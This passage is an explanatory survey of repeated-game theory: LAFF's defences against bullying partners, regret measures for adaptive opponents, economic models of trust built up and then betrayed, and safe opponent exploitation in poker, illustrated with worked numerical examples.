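If the partner insists in every round, the learner's best response is to yield, since 0.25 is better than 0. The partner then gets 1 a round, the most it can get in this game. The partner only has to know that the learner will adapt, and it doesn't need to hide its strategy. The faster the learner adapts, the fewer rounds the partner spends at 0 before the learner yields. DiGiovanni and Tewari call such a partner a bully.

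Their remedy is to make bullying earn less than cooperating, and to let the other side know it. Suppose both players see the same coin toss in every round, and the learner insists on heads and yields on tails. A partner who cooperates does the opposite each time, and both average 0.625. A bully who always insists earns 0 on heads and 1 on tails, so it averages only 0.5. But the learner also does worse against the bully by being firm, averaging 0.125, half of what it would get by always yielding. Firmness therefore makes sense only if the partner, or whoever chose the partner's algorithm, responds to the incentive.

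### A fair division and the punishment behind it

To judge whether a demand is unfair, DiGiovanni and Tewari start from each player's *security value*, the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other does. In Chicken this is 0.25, which either player can guarantee by yielding. Their standard of fairness is the *egalitarian bargaining solution*, the division that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. The players may use a shared coin to reach it. In Chicken it gives each player 0.625, a gain of 0.375.

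A bully in Chicken loses by departing from the fair division even if the learner never punishes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner has to punish. Dividing Axelrod's payoffs by five gives 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 0.6 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection and 0 for the victim. The fair division is mutual cooperation, and the security value is 0.2. DiGiovanni and Tewari call a division *enforceable* if

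*K u* ≥ *K s* + *r* + ε,

where *K* is the number of rounds of punishment, *u* is the partner's average payoff under the division, *s* is its security value, *r* is the most it can gain by deviating once, and ε is a positive safety margin. Here *u* is 0.6, *s* is 0.2 and *r* is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With one round of punishment, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.6 + ε, so the condition fails. With two rounds, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8 + ε, so the condition holds for any margin up to 0.4.

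The condition is conservative because it assumes that the partner earns its security value while the learner punishes it. Under DiGiovanni and Tewari's policy, the learner keeps punishing until the partner has gone two full rounds without deviating. A partner who defects once and wants to restore cooperation must therefore cooperate twice while the learner defects. The partner earns 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 over the three rounds, compared with 1.8 from steady cooperation. The learner earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, slightly more than it would have earned from steady cooperation. With only one round of punishment, the partner would still lose by defecting, but the learner would earn 1 over two rounds instead of 1.2, so it needs the second round to make up its loss.

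### How LAFF moves between following and leading

A learner that always enforced the fair division would be safe from bullies, but it would miss partners who offer something better. DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), looks for the best available arrangement and falls back on enforcement when it finds signs of exploitation. It is designed for three classes of partner, each with its own standard of success:

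- A *bounded-memory* partner follows a fixed rule that depends on the last few rounds, and it has some chance of playing any action after any history. LAFF should do about as well as the best response to that rule.
- A *follower* learns a best response once the learner has settled on a fixed policy, as long as the result meets the follower's own standard of fairness. If the follower accepts nothing less than the fair division, LAFF should get its fair share. If the follower accepts anything, LAFF should get the most it can enforce, which DiGiovanni and Tewari call the *bully value*.
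- An *adversarial* partner may do anything at all. LAFF should get at least its security value.

LAFF doesn't know which class it faces. It has four sub-algorithms and tries them in a fixed order, starting with the ones that could earn the most:

| Step | Sub-algorithm | What it plays | Average it has to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | a best response learned by trial and error | bully value |
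| 2 | Bully Leader | the enforceable division that is best for LAFF | bully value |
| 3 | Conditional Follower | as in step 1 | fair share |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | the fair division, with punishment | fair share |
| 5 | Conditional Follower | as in step 1 | security value |
| 6 | Conditional Maximin | the strategy that guarantees the security value | none |

Because of Step 2, LAFF exploits partners who let it. In the scaled prisoner's dilemma with two rounds of punishment, it can require the partner to cooperate in every round while LAFF defects in almost a third of them. LAFF then averages a payoff of about 0.73 per round and the partner about 0.4. This is a form of *extortion*, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best reply while the extorter keeps the larger share of the gain.

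After each block of rounds, LAFF compares the current sub-algorithm's average with its target. It moves to the next step only if the average falls short by more than an allowed margin, which shrinks the longer the sub-algorithm has been in use. LAFF therefore doesn't abandon a promising sub-algorithm because of a bad start, but it does move on after a lasting shortfall. It never goes back to an earlier step.

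Conditional Follower and Conditional Maximin also check for exploitation within each block, every 100 rounds if the block has 10,000. Conditional Follower checks LAFF's own earnings and counts it as exploitation if their average is below a chosen fairness threshold by more than the slack. Conditional Maximin checks the partner's earnings and reacts when they rise above a level close to the partner's fair share, because a partner earning that much against purely defensive play may be profiting at LAFF's expense.

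In either case LAFF switches to the Egalitarian Leader's policy. Whatever the partner does, LAFF first plays its part of the fair division for as many rounds as a punishment would last, so that the partner isn't punished for moves from before the new terms applied. After that, it punishes the partner for any deviation in the previous few rounds and otherwise keeps to the fair division. If Conditional Maximin triggered the switch, LAFF keeps this policy for the rest of the game. If Conditional Follower triggered it, LAFF uses the policy whenever it would otherwise be following.

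This is an attractive compromise for a learner that needs to guard against false repentance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a former exploiter can restore cooperation in two rounds, so LAFF doesn't shut out partners who really change. But the partner loses 0.8 points with each cycle of betrayal and repentance, and can no longer get LAFF to follow its lead. This calculation assumes that every round has the same payoffs, and the deterrent is much weaker when the stakes vary.

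### What the guarantee is worth

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's regret against each class grows no faster than roughly *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/*T*^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. The theorem excludes adversarial partners who do too well against defensive play and bounded-memory partners who never let LAFF reach its fairness threshold, because LAFF punishes both instead of adapting to them.

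They also prove that LAFF is *non-exploitable* whenever the fair division is enforceable. The definition covers bounded-memory partners who keep the learner clearly below its fairness threshold and would earn more than their own fair share against defensive play. In the long run, such a partner's average payoff against LAFF can't exceed its fair share by any fixed margin.

This covers a bully with a fixed rule, but not a partner that behaves well for half the game and then changes its rule, as in most of the attacks described so far. However, one of the lemmas bounds what any partner, even one that changes tactics, can earn while LAFF plays the Egalitarian Leader's policy. Over 200,000 rounds and with a 5% error level, the bound allows about 3,700 points more than the fair share, or 0.02 a round. A manipulator's main opportunity is therefore the period before LAFF detects exploitation.

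That period can be very long. In a game with two actions and a memory of two rounds, Conditional Follower has to learn how to play in 1,024 situations, each defined by recent moves and coin tosses. If we ignore constant factors, the theoretical slack for its exploitation test is still about 0.65 a round after 200,000 rounds. LAFF can't fall 0.65 below a fair share of 0.6, so in the prisoner's dilemma the test would detect nothing in a game of that length. The theorem guarantees only what happens eventually, so on these numbers it wouldn't protect a learner in an ordinary relationship.

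The experiments are more encouraging. DiGiovanni and Tewari used four games to tune LAFF's slack for changing sub-algorithms, then tested it on 11 others, with 200,000 rounds per game and 50 trials. In most games, LAFF's total regret levelled off, while a bully's shortfall from its fair share kept growing. But in three games, LAFF's regret grew in proportion to the length of the game against both Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and a forgiving version of tit for tat. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the tuning was off or the games were too short.

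They also ran a tournament of eight algorithms, including one called Bully. As first player, Q-learning averaged 0.68 against Bully, which averaged 0.85. In the same position, LAFF averaged only 0.55, but it held Bully to 0.61. Two copies of LAFF averaged 0.77 and 0.74. Someone who knew the other side was using LAFF would therefore have done best to use LAFF too, rather than Bully. In a simulated population where better-scoring algorithms spread, LAFF took over completely on average across 1,000 runs.

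Bullying was still a good choice against Q-learning, and Bully paired with Q-learning was an equilibrium of the tournament. If both sides choose Bully in the hope of meeting a Q-learner, they average 0.48 and 0.44. The other seven algorithms came from earlier research, and none was built to exploit LAFF's thresholds. The tournament is good evidence that LAFF discourages open bullying, but it didn't test LAFF against a partner who knows how much slack LAFF allows and stays just within that limit.

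LAFF can also be too harsh. DiGiovanni and Tewari note that it punishes partners who leave it with less than its fair share, even when those partners gain nothing from doing so. A fixed fairness threshold may also keep LAFF from cooperating with a partner who has a different but reasonable idea of what is fair.

### Partners no learner can handle

LAFF's guarantees cover three classes of partner, and no algorithm could extend them to every partner. A learner can't tell an unconditional cooperator from grim trigger without defecting, and randomising doesn't solve the problem. Let *p* be the probability that the learner ever defects against a partner who has cooperated so far. In the scaled prisoner's dilemma, a learner that never defects earns 0.6 a round from an unconditional cooperator instead of a possible 1. A learner that defects against grim trigger ends up with at most 0.2 a round instead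 of a possible 0.6. The expected long-run loss is therefore at least 0.4 × (1 − *p*) a round against the cooperator and 0.4 × *p* against grim trigger, so at least one of these losses is 0.2 or more for any *p*.

DiGiovanni and Tewari avoid this case by requiring that a bounded-memory partner have some chance of playing each action after any history. Such a partner can always return to cooperation, so no single experiment can do permanent damage.

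Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner, even if each partner is guaranteed to cooperate with some fixed strategy. Even a patient learner can fail with a partner willing to forgive, so the difficulty extends beyond grim trigger. Learners that eventually settle on a strategy and learners that keep exploring both fail, though against different partners.

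For example, suppose the learner and its partner each gain a point on any day they meet at café A or café B, and the partner has stayed at home so far. If the partner keeps staying at home, the learner must either eventually settle on one café or keep switching between them.

Suppose the learner goes to A every day from day 31 on. Then it never goes to B more than 30 days in a row, so a partner who comes to B only after the learner has gone there 31 days in a row will never come.

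Suppose the learner keeps switching and stays longer each time. The partner would eventually turn up if its requirement were fixed. But a partner who can predict the learner can always require one day more than the learner will stay. If the learner is going to spend 10 days at A, the partner requires 11, and if it then spends 50 days at B, the partner requires 51. If the learner randomises, the partner can set each requirement so high that the learner is very unlikely to meet it.

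Whatever has happened before, either partner will come to the right café if the learner stays there long enough, and from then on the two will meet every day. A learner that had gone to B from the start and stayed would have earned nearly a point a day in the long run, while the adaptive learner earns nothing. More patience wouldn't help, because for any amount of patience there is a partner who requires slightly more.

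These partners are extreme, since they have to be matched to the learner's algorithm and they give up a point a day themselves by staying at home. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore discuss replacing the guarantee for all partners with assumptions under which a partner adapts only in ways that are rational for it. LAFF's follower class reflects such an assumption, since a follower learns a best response to a learner that has settled. Assuming rationality rules out the partners in the café example, but not bullies or manipulators, who behave as they do because they benefit from it.

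### Regret when the partner reacts

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to restrict how partners use their memory. If two players use tit for tat for 1,000 rounds of the scaled prisoner's dilemma, each earns 600. Ordinary regret holds the partner's moves fixed, so defecting throughout would have earned 1,000, and each player's regret is 400. But a partner using tit for tat would have defected too from the second round on, so always defecting would have earned only 200.8.

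Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, define a measure that takes these reactions into account, *repeated policy regret*. In terms of payoffs, it is

the maximum over permitted strategies σ of *U*(σ, ρ) − *U*(π, ρ),

where π is the learner's strategy, ρ is the partner's rule for responding to any history, and *U* is the learner's expected total. The partner's rule stays the same when σ replaces π, but its moves may change. Against tit for tat, the best alternative to steady cooperation is to defect in the last round only, which adds 0.4. The regret of 400 falls to 0.4.

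If strategies can depend on the past in arbitrary ways, no learner can keep this regret low against every partner. Liu and colleagues prove that two restrictions are necessary. The strategy the learner is compared with must not change too quickly, and neither that strategy nor the partner may have perfect memory.

Limiting the partner's memory to the last few rounds isn't enough, because a player can carry information forward in its own moves. DiGiovanni and Tewari describe a version of grim trigger that defects if either player defected in the previous round. After a single betrayal it defects forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next.

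Liu and colleagues use a stronger condition, in which the influence of the past fades. If two histories have the same last *L* rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least 1 − γ^(*L*+1) times its probability after the other, where γ is a constant below 1. If γ is 0.5 and the last nine rounds are the same, earlier events can change the probability of an action by only about 0.1%. This condition rules out grim trigger and the café partners. It makes low regret possible if the comparison strategy also changes slowly, but the general method requires solving an optimisation problem that may be intractable.

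Their practical algorithms need stricter conditions. One minimises a simpler regret that considers changing the strategy in only one round at a time, and its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. This condition applies even when *L* is 0, and it greatly limits how strongly a player can react to anything. If a partner bound by this limit cooperates 80% of the time after the best possible record, it must still cooperate at least 77% of the time after the worst. Tit for tat and any partner who seriously punishes or rewards the learner are far outside this range. In a test where both players used this algorithm, it helped them reach the better of two equilibria in Stag Hunt, a game where both players gain by coordinating. The test did not include a partner trying to exploit the learner.

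Another algorithm minimises repeated policy regret directly. It requires both players to have limited memories and always to keep some chance of playing every action. The partner's strategy must also not change too much in total, though a few abrupt changes are allowed. If the total change in the partner's strategy and the comparison strategy is *D*, an average regret of at most *e* requires on the order of *D*/*e*⁴ rounds. With *D* = 1 and *e* = 0.1, this is 10,000 rounds, ignoring other factors. If the partner changes strategy every 100 rounds, *D* grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so no number of rounds is enough for a regret of 0.1.

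Where the guarantee applies, it helps protect against a single betrayal. The comparison strategy may also change once, so a learner with low regret loses little relative to someone who stopped trusting the partner at the right moment. The guarantee does not protect against a bully, however. In Chicken, the best reply to a partner who always insists is to yield, so a learner with low repeated policy regret yields and earns 0.25. LAFF deters the bully only because its design allows high regret against that partner.

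## Economic models of trust built up and then betrayed

LAFF and the no-regret learners follow fixed procedures, so a manipulator can plan around them. Economists usually study a learner that also plans. This learner knows its partner may be an opportunist, and it decides how much to trust the partner by working out when an opportunist would betray it. Opportunists still betray the learner in these models, because it has to trust partners to some degree to gain anything from the honest ones. Most of the results below describe an equilibrium between the learner and its partner.

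### An adviser who waits for the high stakes

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust a second agent whose motives are uncertain. The second agent can show its reliability only through its actions. It becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that credibility.

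A small example shows how the belief changes (the numbers are illustrative, not Sobel's). In each of two rounds, a client estimates a quantity that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An adviser who knows the quantity makes a report that may be false, and the client learns the truth afterwards. The client loses the square of its error multiplied by a stake, which is 1 in the first round and 6 in the second. Honest advisers always tell the truth, while an opportunist gains whatever the client loses. If the client thinks a report has a 20% chance of being false, its best estimate is 0.2 away from the report. Once it has caught an adviser lying, it ignores the adviser's reports, estimates 0.5 and loses a quarter of the stake.

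Suppose half of all advisers are opportunists. If they all lied in the first round, one true report would prove an adviser honest, so an opportunist could tell the truth once and then win all 6 points. If they all told the truth in the first round, the client would fully believe the first report but learn nothing about the adviser, so it would ignore the second. An opportunist would then do better by lying in the first round. In equilibrium, about a third of opportunists lie in the first round.

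Out of 100 advisers, 50 are honest, about 33 are opportunists who tell the truth in the first round, and about 17 are opportunists who lie in it. After a true report, the client's belief that the adviser is honest rises from 50% to 50/83, or about 60%. The opportunists who told the truth all lie in the second round. The client expects this and sets its estimate 0.4 away from the report, so a lie earns the opportunist 6 × 0.6², or about 2.2. An opportunist exposed in the first round earns 1.5 in the second. The difference of about 0.7 equals what the other opportunists gave up by telling the truth in the first round.

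| Opportunists among advisers | Stake in round 2 | Opportunists who lie in round 1 | Belief in honesty after a true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 68% | 76% |
| 50% | 6 | 33% | 60% |
| 20% | 1 | 83% | 96% |
| 20% | 6 | 0% | 80% |

Raising the later stake makes early honesty weaker evidence that the adviser can be trusted. In the last row, every opportunist tells the truth at first and lies afterwards, so the first report doesn't help the client tell whether the adviser is an opportunist. The client still does better to trust the adviser partly. Its expected loss is 0.96 if it sets its estimate 0.2 away from the second report, compared with 1.5 if it ignores that report.

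With more rounds, the client can be least suspicious just before the betrayal. Suppose 80% of advisers are opportunists, and the stake is 1 in each of the first four rounds and 5 in the fifth. For a client who has heard only true reports so far, the equilibrium chance that the next report is false is 39%, 31%, 20% and 8% in the first four rounds, and 35% in the fifth. An opportunist who has told the truth three times would usually rather wait for the larger stake in the fifth round than lie in the fourth.

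Real clients may be less wary than this. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had people play a game of this type. Telling the truth until the key round and then lying earned more than the other strategies people used, whereas in equilibrium every strategy that opportunists use should earn the same.

In the example, one lie exposes the adviser permanently, because the client always learns the truth and an honest adviser is never wrong. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers whose information is unreliable. An honest adviser can then be mistaken, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being sure that the adviser is dishonest.

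Suppose an honest forecaster is right 90% of the time, and an opportunist, who lies in half of its forecasts, is right 50% of the time. A client who initially thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be either one will put the probability of honesty at 17% after a wrong forecast. Three correct forecasts then raise it to 54%. A client who never again trusted a forecaster after a wrong forecast would prevent this recovery, but would eventually drop every honest forecaster too.

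### A government whose type can change

Forgiveness is also reasonable if partners sometimes really change. *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) studies a government that deals with many households. In each period, households decide whether to produce goods. A trustworthy government always taxes output at a fixed rate, while an opportunistic one can confiscate all of it. Each period there is a small chance that one type of government replaces the other, and households can't see this happen.

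If types never changed, a patient opportunist would never confiscate, because doing so once would permanently destroy its reputation. Phelan proves that this good behaviour disappears if types can change, however rarely, as long as both sides base their behaviour only on the households' current belief about the government. After a confiscation, households know that a trustworthy government may have since taken over. If they expected every opportunist to confiscate again, they would produce very little, and an opportunist could gain an excellent reputation by leaving that small amount alone. If they expected no opportunist to confiscate again, they would all produce, and confiscation would carry no penalty. An opportunist must therefore confiscate at random for a while.

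The path below applies Phelan's formulas to one illustrative case. A household gains 0.4 by producing if the government only taxes it and loses 0.4 if the government confiscates its output, so it is willing to produce if the risk of confiscation is at most 50%. The tax takes 20% of output, each type of government has a 2% chance of being replaced each period, and the government values the next period at 90% of the present one.

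| Periods since last confiscation without another | Belief that government is trustworthy | Households that produce | Chance that an opportunist confiscates | Overall risk of confiscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 24% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 6% | 46% | 53% | 50% |
| 2 | 13% | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| 4 | 55% | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| 5 or more | 98% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

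Each period without a confiscation roughly doubles the households' belief that the government is trustworthy, because half of the governments with the same record would have confiscated. Production also rises steadily, although the risk to a household stays at 50% for the first four periods because an opportunist becomes more likely to confiscate as trust returns, which offsets the growing chance that the government is trustworthy. Once every household produces, an opportunist has no more trust to gain and confiscates for certain, so a government that still doesn't confiscate is almost certainly trustworthy.

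An early version of *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan, 2001) compares this pattern with countries where policy was stable for long periods until the government suddenly broke its promises, as when Brazil froze all bank accounts and Argentina massively devalued its currency. The comparison is loose, since governments also break promises during crises they didn't choose.

In the example, governments confiscate in about 27% of periods in the long run. If an opportunistic government has a 0.1% chance of replacement instead of 2%, trust takes nine periods to recover fully instead of four. The long-run rate of confiscation also rises to about 48%, mostly because trustworthy governments are in power about 5% of the time instead of half the time. Opportunistic governments confiscate slightly less often, in about 50% of their periods instead of 55%.

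Both sides can do better if households also respond directly to past behavior. Phelan describes another equilibrium in which a confiscation triggers a lockout, a fixed period when households produce nothing, after which they trust the government fully. An opportunist behaves well from then on if it would lose more from a new lockout than it could gain by confiscating. The lockout lasts about as long as trust takes to recover in the first equilibrium. In the example, this is long enough to deter an opportunist when the chance of replacement is 0.1%, but too short when it is 2%. When partners really do change often, a reformed partner therefore regains trust sooner, but one that has not reformed also faces a weaker penalty.

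### Partners who see only a limited record

A betrayal can also lose its effect because later partners never hear of it. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a market in which new entrants see only the last few periods of a long-lived player's behavior. An opportunist can wait until entrants can no longer see a betrayal, much as a manipulator can refill the memory of a learner that counts only the last *m* rounds. But the entrants in this model are fully rational, and they gradually extend trust even to a player whose record shows it to be an opportunist.

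Suppose the long-lived player is a shop. A customer who sees a recent betrayal knows that the shop is dishonest, but also that it is now working towards a clean record. Cheating now would gain the shop little and force it to start again, so the customer can safely trust it a little. The next customer can trust it slightly more, and this continues until customers can no longer see the betrayal. The shop cheats these later customers, who can't distinguish it from an honest one. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a *reputation bubble*, because informed customers profit from the rising trust at the expense of uninformed ones who come later.

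In their earlier working paper *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz use *K* for the number of periods that partners can see, and they find that limiting the record changes equilibrium behaviour dramatically. As a simple illustration, suppose that 10% of shops are honest and the rest are opportunists that honour *K* deals and then break one, so that each betrays once every *K* + 1 deals. With *K* = 4, a customer who sees a clean record has a 64% chance of meeting an opportunist that is about to cheat. With *K* = 19, the chance is 31%. A longer record therefore makes betrayal rarer and a clean history better evidence of honesty, provided that opportunists are patient enough to rebuild their records each time.

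If memory is too short, there may be no reputation to build. *Essays on reputation and repeated games* studies a game between a mechanic and its customers in which concern for reputation harms everyone when customers see the full history. If customers' memory fades fast enough, the mechanic acts only on its immediate interests. An opportunist then cheats at the first chance, but an honest mechanic can be better off because it no longer has to avoid necessary repairs that might look like fraud.

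### Small stakes as a test

These opportunists are dangerous because they wait to betray a partner until they would gain a lot from it. In the economist Joel Watson's models of small but rising stakes, including the one in *Starting Small and Commitment*, untrustworthy partners reveal themselves early, while they can do little damage. The doubling stakes described at the start had the opposite effect because the manipulator always gained by waiting. Whether small stakes reveal a bad partner therefore depends on how fast the stakes grow and how much the partner cares about the future.

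Suppose again that each side earns *s* when a stake of *s* is honoured, and that the learner loses *s* when its partner betrays it. A trustworthy partner would gain 2*s* by betraying, and an untrustworthy one 6*s*. Both types of partner value the next round at 70% of the present one. If the stake starts at 1 and grows by 10% a round, an untrustworthy partner gets 6 by betraying immediately. If it waits one round, it gets 1 + 0.7 × 1.1 × 6, or about 5.6. It would get even less by waiting longer, so it betrays in the first round. The trustworthy partner never betrays, because at the starting stake it gets about 4.3 by continuing to cooperate and only 2 by betraying, and both amounts grow in proportion to the stake.

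If the stake grows by 30% each round, waiting one round is worth about 6.5, so the untrustworthy partner keeps cooperating as long as the growth continues. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the stake grows by more than about 19% each round. A partner who cares more about the future will wait even at slower growth rates, and a very patient one will pass any test of this kind.

But early exposure isn't always better for the learner. Suppose the stake starts at 1 and grows by 30% each round, and the partner cooperates for ten rounds, then betrays in the eleventh. The learner has earned about 43 by then and loses about 14. If the partner had betrayed in the first round, the learner would have lost 1 and earned nothing. Early exposure is more useful if the learner has a better partner to turn to or couldn't recover from one large loss.

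Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find a similar reason to avoid exposing a partner too soon. In one of their examples, a manufacturer knows more about demand than a retailer and recommends a price. The manufacturer can't directly observe whether the retailer shares its aims or is biased towards a different price. It prefers to share its information even with a biased retailer. But after the retailer has acted on its bias once, the manufacturer can no longer communicate with it, and both lose.

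In the model, the right decision is either 0 or 1, and a biased retailer wants a decision that is higher by *b*. Following the manufacturer's wishes costs the retailer *b*² times the current stake, while making a decision without information costs a quarter of the stake. For the retailer to be indifferent between cooperating and betraying in every period, each stake must be 4*b*² times the last. Dividing a total stake of 100 over four periods gives:

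| Bias *b* | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 25.7 | 57.8 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 18.8 | 75.3 |

A greater conflict of interest calls for a smaller start and faster growth, because the retailer needs a larger future reward to resist the temptation to betray now. The retailer chooses at random between cooperation and betrayal so that its reputation improves at a suitable pace. If it betrayed too often, the manufacturer would have no reason to tell the truth in the current period. If it betrayed too rarely, cooperation would hardly improve its reputation, and the manufacturer would stop telling the truth later.

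Unlike in Watson's models, a biased partner may therefore survive until the end, when the stakes are highest and nothing restrains it. The manufacturer accepts this because it gains more from the truthful exchanges along the way than from an early test. Atakan and colleagues prove that rising stakes are the unique best arrangement only if the possible bias is large and the retailer's initial reputation is poor. They consider only equilibria in which the past affects play only through the manufacturer's current belief about the retailer.

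### Raise-the-stakes and its critics

Biologists have asked whether gradual trust could evolve without anyone foreseeing a betrayal. In 1998, Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a strategy called *raise-the-stakes*. It starts with a small investment in its partner, invests more when the partner matches or exceeds that amount, and drops to the partner's level when the partner gives less. They argued that it could spread among individuals who don't cooperate, and could resist partners who try to give slightly less than they receive. A year later, Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli objected that the strategy evolves into defection.

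A calculation that is not from their model shows one way this could happen. Suppose each unit invested takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 1.2, and each relationship lasts five rounds. Two players who start at 1 and add 1 every round each invest 15 units and earn 3 points. A variant that starts at 1 but never raises its investment receives 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 from such a player, because that player repeatedly raises its investment to 2 and then drops back to 1. The variant earns 3.4 points and the other player loses 1, so the variant spreads.

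When every player invests 1 in every round, each earns 1 point. A variant that starts by investing 0.5 then earns 1.1, because its partner invests 1 in the first round before dropping to 0.5. This variant spreads in turn, and variants that start even lower succeed for the same reason until nobody invests anything.

Longer relationships prevent this decline. Over ten rounds, two players who raise the stakes earn 11 points each, while the variant that never raises them earns 8 against one of these players. Starting at 0.5 in a population that always invests 1 is also no longer an advantage, since it earns 1.6 points instead of 2. Higher returns on each investment have a similar effect. If one unit is worth 2 to the receiver, refusing to raise the stakes is an advantage in a relationship of two rounds but not in one of three.

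## Game-playing programs that model their opponents

Partners who raise the stakes together can both gain, but players in a zero-sum game such as two-player poker have no reason to cooperate. A poker program still has to decide how much to adjust to what its opponent seems to be doing, and an opponent who knows this can mislead it.

The cautious choice is to play a Nash equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this guarantees the program at least the *value of the game* on average, whatever the opponent does. But it wins less than it could from weak players. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) point out in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that raising every hand against an opponent who always folds earns far more than any equilibrium strategy, because equilibrium strategies sometimes fold bad hands.

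The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much worse it does, against the opponent best able to beat it, than the result the player could have guaranteed. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Raising every hand is highly exploitable, since the opponent can start calling with good cards at any time.

### Feigning a weakness

Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate exactly how much a player can earn by feigning weakness. Each player puts one chip into the pot and gets one card from a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player bets another chip or checks. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the pot. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet, in which case the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary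 and Turrini, 2023) gives the value of the game to the first player as −1/18 of a chip per hand, which is negative because the second player sees the first player's move before acting.

Suppose the program goes first. In one equilibrium strategy, it always bets with the king, bluffs by betting with the jack a third of the time, and checks with the queen, calling two-thirds of the bets that follow. An opponent who holds the queen and faces a bet does equally well by calling or folding. Calling every time therefore costs it nothing, but makes it look like a player who can't be bluffed. The program's best response is to stop bluffing. Once it does, a bet always means a king, so the opponent can fold every queen and gain 1/18 of a chip per hand. (These figures and the worked hands below follow from the rules of the game and do not come from a published example.)

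Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, named this the *get-taught-and-exploited problem*. The opponent teaches the program a false weakness, then punishes the response.

How long the opponent can profit depends on how the program updates its model. Ganzfried and Sandholm's 2011 program, Deviation-Based Best Response, starts by assuming that the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, and counts this assumption as if it were a number of hands already seen. Its estimate of how often the opponent takes an action is

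(*N* × *p* + *c*) / (*N* + *n*),

where *p* is the equilibrium frequency, *N* the number of imaginary hands, *n* the number of real ones and *c* the number of times the opponent took the action. Jeary and Turrini set *N* to 5 in their own tests. If the equilibrium frequency of raising is 50%, an opponent who doesn't raise in the first five hands brings the estimate down to 25%. After 100 hands without a raise, it stands at about 2%, and the opponent must then raise 100 times in a row to bring it back to 50%. The model forms quickly and corrects itself slowly, which suits a manipulator on both counts.

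Poker programs have good reason to learn an opponent's play quickly. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, note that games against people last a few hundred hands at most. Deviation-Based Best Response won significantly more than an approximate equilibrium strategy against several opponents in limit Texas hold'em, including programs from recent competitions. But those opponents were not trying to mislead it, and it has no guarantee against one that is.

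### An account of expected winnings

A program that tries to protect itself by risking only what it has already won can still lose money on average, as Ganzfried and Sandholm explain. Suppose a program is $50 ahead halfway through 100 rounds of a game whose value is zero, and then plays a strategy that can lose at most $1 a round for the rest. The opponent may have been playing an equilibrium strategy all along, in which case the $50 was luck. If luck is equally likely to leave the program $50 ahead or $50 behind, and the program takes risks only when it is ahead, then a perfect opponent leaves it with nothing in the first case and −$50 in the second. It loses $25 on average in a game where it could have guaranteed an average of zero.

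In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded that no program could exploit an opponent by leaving equilibrium and still guarantee the value of the game. They disproved this in *Safe opponent exploitation* (2012), with a method that depends on telling an opponent's mistakes apart from the program's good luck.

They call such a mistake a *gift*. An opponent gives a gift when its strategy is not a best response to at least one of the program's equilibrium strategies. In Kuhn poker, calling with the jack is a gift against the strategy above. When the opponent holds the jack, the program bets only with the king, so calling always loses an extra chip. Calling with the queen is not a gift, because folding would have done no better.

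The program keeps an account, *k*, which starts at zero. After each hand it applies the rule

new *k* = old *k* + *u*(σ, τ) − *v*,

where σ is the strategy it has just played, *v* is the value of the game and *u* is the program's expected payoff. The opponent's strategy τ is the one that does best against σ while still matching the card and the moves that the program saw. The program therefore assumes perfect play in every situation that didn't come up. In the next hand, it may play any strategy whose exploitability is at most *k*.

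Here are six hands, with the account in eighteenths of a chip. The program stops bluffing whenever the account holds at least one eighteenth, the amount at risk in each hand.

| Hand | Program's strategy | What happens | Chips won | Change in account | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equilibrium | Program bets the king, queen folds | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Equilibrium | Program bets the king, jack calls | +2 | +3 | 3 |
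| 3 | No bluffs | Program checks the jack, then folds to a king | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | No bluffs | Program bets the king, queen calls | +2 | +2 | 4 |
| 5 | No bluffs | Program bets the king, queen folds | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | No bluffs | Program checks the jack, queen checks | −1 | −1 | 2 |

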